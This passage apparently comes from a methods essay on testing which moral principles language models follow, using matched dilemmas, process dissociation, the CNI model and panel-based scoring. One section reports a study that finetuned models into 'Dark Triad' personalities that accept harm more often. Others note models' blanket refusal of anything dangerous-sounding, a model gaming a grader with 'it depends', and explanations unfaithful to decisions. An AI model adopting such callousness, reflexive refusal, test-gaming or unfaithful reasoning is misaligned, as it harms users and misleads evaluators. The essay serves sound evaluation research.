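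People asked to classify the cases may adjust their account of the rules and outcomes to fit their choice, as Baron and Goodwin suspect some participants did. It is harder for an annotator to adjust how her verdict changes from one version to the next, especially if she sees the versions on different days.

The researcher should store the versions as a matched set and compare the model's answers within it. The versions share nearly all their wording, so an unusual phrase can't explain a difference between the answers unless it is part of the edit. She should then write similar sets about other settings, such as a landlord who opens a tenant's post, and ask each question several times, because a model's answers vary from run to run. Some edits should be trivial, such as moving the story from Tuesday to Thursday. If the model changes its verdict in 30% of the sets when the suffering is removed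 and in 25% when the day changes, the suffering has little effect on the verdict.

### Process dissociation

Few models will match any column of the table perfectly, so the researcher also needs to measure how strongly each consideration affects the answers. Psychologists can do this for people with *process dissociation*, a technique from memory research. It compares situations in which two tendencies favour the same response with situations in which they favour different ones. Conway and Gawronski (2013) applied it to moral dilemmas in *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*.

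Each participant received ten dilemmas, each in two versions. In the incongruent version of one dilemma, a driver can avoid a mother and child only by swerving into an old woman, so swerving causes harm but saves more people. In the congruent version, a group of children stands where the old woman was, so swerving causes harm and saves fewer people. *Deontological Dilemma Response Tendencies and Sensorimotor Representations of Harm to Others* describes another pair from the same set, in which people hiding from soldiers could smother a crying baby. The soldiers would otherwise murder them in the incongruent version, but only force them to do hard labour in the congruent version.

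The method assumes that each answer comes about in one of three ways. With probability *U*, the person goes by outcomes, so she rejects the harm in the congruent version and accepts it in the incongruent one. If she doesn't go by outcomes, then with probability *D* she rejects the harm in both versions. Otherwise she accepts it in both. Her chances of rejecting the harm are therefore

*P*(reject | congruent) = *U* + (1 − *U*)*D*

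*P*(reject | incongruent) = (1 − *U*)*D*.

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves *U*, and dividing the second by (1 − *U*) gives *D*:

*U* = *P*(reject | congruent) − *P*(reject | incongruent)

*D* = *P*(reject | incongruent) / (1 − *U*).

The same formulas work for the manager if Case 3 is the congruent version and Case 5 the incongruent one. If a model answers "wrong" to 95% of cases like Case 3 and 60% of cases like Case 5, *U* is 0.35 and *D* is 0.60/0.65, or about 0.92. This model usually answers that reading the messages is wrong whatever happens, but the suffering also affects its answers somewhat.

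The congruent cases are essential because two different models can look identical on the incongruent cases alone. A model that rejects all congruent harm and half of incongruent harm has *U* = 0.5 and *D* = 1. A model that rejects half of each, as if tossing a coin, has *U* = 0 and *D* = 0.5.

Some evidence suggests that *U* and *D* measure different things in people. Conway and Gawronski found that giving participants a second mental task lowered *U* but not *D*, while encouraging empathy raised *D* but not *U*. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* (Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch, 2020) cites an analysis of 40 studies in which the correlation between the two was only 0.10. Ludwig and colleagues are less sure what *D* measures, since it may reflect a feeling of aversion to harm, a rule the person consciously accepts, or both. Neither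 a *U* score nor a *D* score shows that someone holds a moral theory.

### What the formulas assume

The calculation assumes that the researcher has classified the dilemmas as the participants would, which is the assumption that most worries Baron and Goodwin. It also assumes that *U* and *D* are the same in both versions, even though the participant is reading different stories, and that anyone moved by neither outcomes nor an objection to harm will accept the harm.

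The last assumption is a particular problem for language models, which may have learned to refuse anything that sounds dangerous. A model that rejects the harm 80% of the time, whatever the story, gets *U* = 0 and *D* = 0.8. Its high *D* looks like a strong commitment to duty but reflects only a general tendency to refuse.

*Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas* (Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) proposed the *CNI model* to separate this habit from the rest. The model uses four versions of each dilemma instead of two. The action does more good than harm in two versions and more harm than good in the other two. Within each pair, a norm forbids the action in one version and requires it in the other. For the private messages, a version that requires action might ask whether the manager should stop a colleague who is about to read them.

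The model again works in steps. With probability *C*, the answer follows the consequences. Failing that, it follows the norm with probability *N*. If neither happens, the person chooses not to act with probability *I*. When a norm forbids an action that would do more good than harm, for example,

*P*(act) = *C* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*).

Someone who refuses to act in all four versions has *C* = 0, *N* = 0 and *I* = 1. Process dissociation would give her *D* = 1.

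Baron and Goodwin doubt that anyone can write the two extra versions fairly. Most people think the rule against killing is much stronger than any rule that requires stopping someone else from killing. Intervening also has consequences of its own, such as a colleague's anger. The model counts a preference for doing nothing separately from norms, but that preference is arguably a deontological principle itself ("first, do no harm").

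Gawronski, Conway and colleagues (2020), in *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making*, reply that the model describes patterns in people's answers, not their thoughts. They accept that a preference for inaction can be a kind of deontological response, but think it should be distinguished from following norms both when they forbid action and when they require it. In 23 of their published studies, the model's predictions differed significantly from the data only twice.

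They also rechecked their own six dilemmas and now advise researchers to leave one out. In that dilemma, about paying a ransom for a journalist, changing the norm made no significant difference to the answers in six of eight studies and had the opposite of the intended effect in the other two. Averaging over all six dilemmas had hidden the problem, so anyone testing a language model should look at each set of cases separately.

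There is also evidence against the assumption that the probabilities stay the same across versions. *Invariance violations and the CNI model of moral judgments* (2023) reports experiments that tested it by giving participants the option to skip a dilemma, and found violations. The numbers from either method therefore summarize how answers change between versions better than they measure what goes on in a person or a model.

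### Language models with dark personalities

No one seems to have run the direct experiment yet, on a model that has learned only from congruent moral labels, but one finetuning study has used both kinds of dilemma. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) wanted to create models with the antisocial traits that psychologists group as the Dark Triad: narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. They finetuned seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, on personality questionnaires. A typical training example pairs the statement "It is wise to flatter important people" with the answer that the model strongly agrees.

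The Machiavellian models trained on only 36 items, and the "Dark" models, which combined all three traits, on only about 140. None of the items was an instruction to endorse harm in a dilemma. Lulla and colleagues then asked each model five times whether to take the harmful action in congruent and incongruent dilemmas like Conway and Gawronski's.

The first two columns of figures below are their averages. *U* and *D* were calculated for this report from those group averages.

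| Models | Accept harm, congruent | Accept harm, incongruent | *U* | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 22.3% | 49.6% | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| Dark | 44.3% | 71.9% | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Narcissistic | 40.3% | 67.5% | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Psychopathic | 50.2% | 70.6% | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Machiavellian | 54.0% | 71.2% | 0.17 | 0.35 |

The baseline models rejected harm in 77.7% of congruent dilemmas and 50.4% of incongruent ones, so *U* is 0.777 − 0.504 = 0.273 and *D* is 0.504/0.727 = 0.69. For the Dark models, *U* is 0.557 − 0.281 = 0.276 and *D* is 0.281/0.724 = 0.39.

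If the method's assumptions hold, the training left the Dark models about as responsive to outcomes as before but much less inclined to reject harm for its own sake. A researcher who had used only incongruent dilemmas might have concluded that the training made the models more utilitarian, since their acceptance of harm for the greater good rose from 50% to 72%. The congruent dilemmas count against that conclusion, because the Dark models also accepted harm that did no good overall twice as often.

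The same thing happens with people. In ordinary sacrificial dilemmas, people who score high on psychopathy look more utilitarian than others. But in one study that Gawronski and colleagues describe, high scorers were less sensitive than low scorers to both norms (*N* was 0.00 against 0.36) and consequences (*C* was 0.13 against 0.27).

*U* doesn't stay steady under every kind of training. It fell for the psychopathic and Machiavellian models, but the Machiavellian models may simply have learned to say yes more often. If the baseline models had accepted the harm regardless of the story in 42% of cases and answered normally in the rest, they would have accepted about 55% of congruent harm and 71% of incongruent harm, which is almost exactly what the Machiavellian models did. Dilemmas in which a norm requires action could help test this simpler explanation, but the two-version design has none.

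Averages further limit what we can infer. *U* is a simple difference, and its average across seven models can stay level while it rises in some and falls in others. *D* is a ratio, so calculating it from average rejection rates doesn't generally give the average *D*. Suppose one model rejects all congruent harm and 20% of incongruent harm, and another rejects 40% of each. Their *D* values are 1.0 and 0.4, which average 0.7, but their average rejection rates give a *D* of 0.5. The Dark models' acceptance rates varied a lot, with standard deviations of 22 points on congruent dilemmas and 18 on incongruent ones. Someone with the individual answers should therefore calculate *U* and *D* for each model before averaging.

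There are other reasons for caution. The models were instructed to emulate the traits, so they may have been role-playing. Lulla and colleagues also report that the finetuned models were worse at following instructions, because they had adapted too closely to the short answers in the training data. And the baseline models already accepted harm in 22% of dilemmas where both principles supposedly reject it. Without checking how the models understood those dilemmas, it's hard to say whether they were callous, confused or interpreting them differently from the researchers.

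### Reasons before and after the answer

It would be much easier to ask a model why it gave its verdict. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) collected such reasons with a framework they call MoralLens. They wrote 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and it can save only one of two groups, which varied in size and in features such as age, sex and occupation. Another language model sorted the reasons into 16 types, eight consequentialist (such as saving the most lives) and eight deontological (such as treating everyone equally).

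They asked the model to reason step by step before deciding in one condition, and to decide first and explain afterwards in the other. The balance of reasons is the share of consequentialist reasons minus the share of deontological ones, so it runs from −1 to 1.

| Order | Balance of reasons | Tendency to save the larger group (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons first | 0.052 | 0.792 |
| Decision first | 0.230 | 0.641 |

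About 53% of the models' reasons were consequentialist when they gave them before deciding, and about 61% were when they gave them afterwards. Samway and colleagues describe the reasoning before a decision as mainly deontological, but their own average is close to even, with slightly more consequentialist reasons.

The order also changed the decisions. Models that reasoned first saved the larger group more often, although they gave fewer consequentialist reasons. The explanations given after a decision were therefore partly explanations of different choices. Even within the first format, models that often appealed to equality, which counts as deontological, tended to save the larger group. Someone who values every life equally may well want to save five people instead of one, so knowing only that a model reasons "deontologically" isn't enough to predict what it will do.

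Across models, reasons given before the decision correlated more strongly with it than reasons given afterwards. Samway and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning before an answer is more faithful to how the model decides, though they acknowledge that they can't establish cause. The comparison is between models, so it doesn't show that a particular reason produced a particular decision. They checked the automatic sorting against human labels for only two models, and only on answers that gave reasons first.

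Verdicts on incongruent cases are better evidence of which principle a model follows than its explanations are. A model that answers "wrong" to Case 3 can cite the employee's right to privacy, her suffering or both, and all of these fit the verdict. If it then answers "permissible" to Case 5, the right to privacy evidently wasn't enough to condemn the manager, whatever explanation the model gave. Machidon and colleagues' finding that models match people's verdicts while giving different grounds is a reason to run this test, but not a substitute for it.

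A model's explanations still help a researcher decide which cases to write. If the manager's authority keeps appearing in them, she can add a version in which a junior colleague reads the messages. She can also paste a reason into the prompt and see whether the verdict changes.

Verdicts can also depend on how the question is asked. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues found across six studies that people can reverse their view of which of two acts is more moral when researchers ask differently. Models may well do the same, so the researcher should ask the question as users will and try at least one other format. If a model follows the duty when choosing between "wrong" and "permissible" but not when advising a manager, it doesn't have one principle for both tasks.

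### What counts as the right answer

A researcher can test which principle a model follows without knowing the right answer. She reports how often the model's verdict changed with suffering and how often it changed with permission. She needs a right answer only to score the model, and the annotators don't supply one on an incongruent case. For example, the earlier panel of 100 split 53 to 47 on Case 2, where only Mia gets a resit.

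Evaluators usually score the model against the majority's verdict. "Permissible" then earns full marks and "wrong" earns nothing, although 47 of the 100 panelists answered "wrong". Six more votes for "wrong" would have reversed the result, and a difference that small is well within chance for a panel of this size. A high score would show that the model shares the principle of a bare majority, which is worth knowing but doesn't establish moral competence. A single right answer makes more sense for a moderation tool whose developer has openly chosen a principle.

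The researcher could instead compare the model's probabilities with the panel's votes. A model that matches the 53 to 47 split has the lowest possible cross-entropy loss, 0.691, while one that gives "permissible" a probability of 95% has a loss of 1.44. But a model that gives each verdict 50% regardless of the case has a loss of 0.693. On a nearly even split, this score can't distinguish that model from one that has learned how the panel disagrees.

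Asking about each group separately fixes this. Of the people who said that the school hurt Mia in Case 1, 75% found Case 2 permissible, compared with 20% of those who cited unequal treatment. A model that predicts both figures has an average loss of 0.54, while guessing has a loss of 0.69. This is the best way to score a model that researchers use to study opinion, but it is a poor guide to how a chatbot should behave, because a teacher who asks what to do about Mia doesn't want an answer drawn at random in proportion to the votes.

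A chatbot can instead state the conflict by telling the teacher what follows from each principle. A grader can check whether the answer mentions both considerations, connects each to the right verdict and avoids claiming that everyone agrees. A model could try to game the test by always answering "it depends", so the test must also include cases like Case 1 and Case 7, where a model should lose marks for inventing a conflict.

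Annotators can help decide when such an answer is appropriate. The members of a split panel may each be sure of their view, or they may feel torn and narrowly favor one side. *Norm conflicts and morality* (Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer, 2026) extends the CNI model to cover people who are torn between the two tendencies. An annotation form could offer "I can see both sides" as an extra answer. If most of the panel ticked it, a chatbot that described the conflict would be closer to their view than one that gave either verdict.

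Even if the model states the conflict, the test should still include a forced choice. The teacher may reply that she has to decide by Friday and ask what the chatbot would do. A model that describes both sides fairly could still recommend the same side every time, and its developer should check for this before teachers use it.
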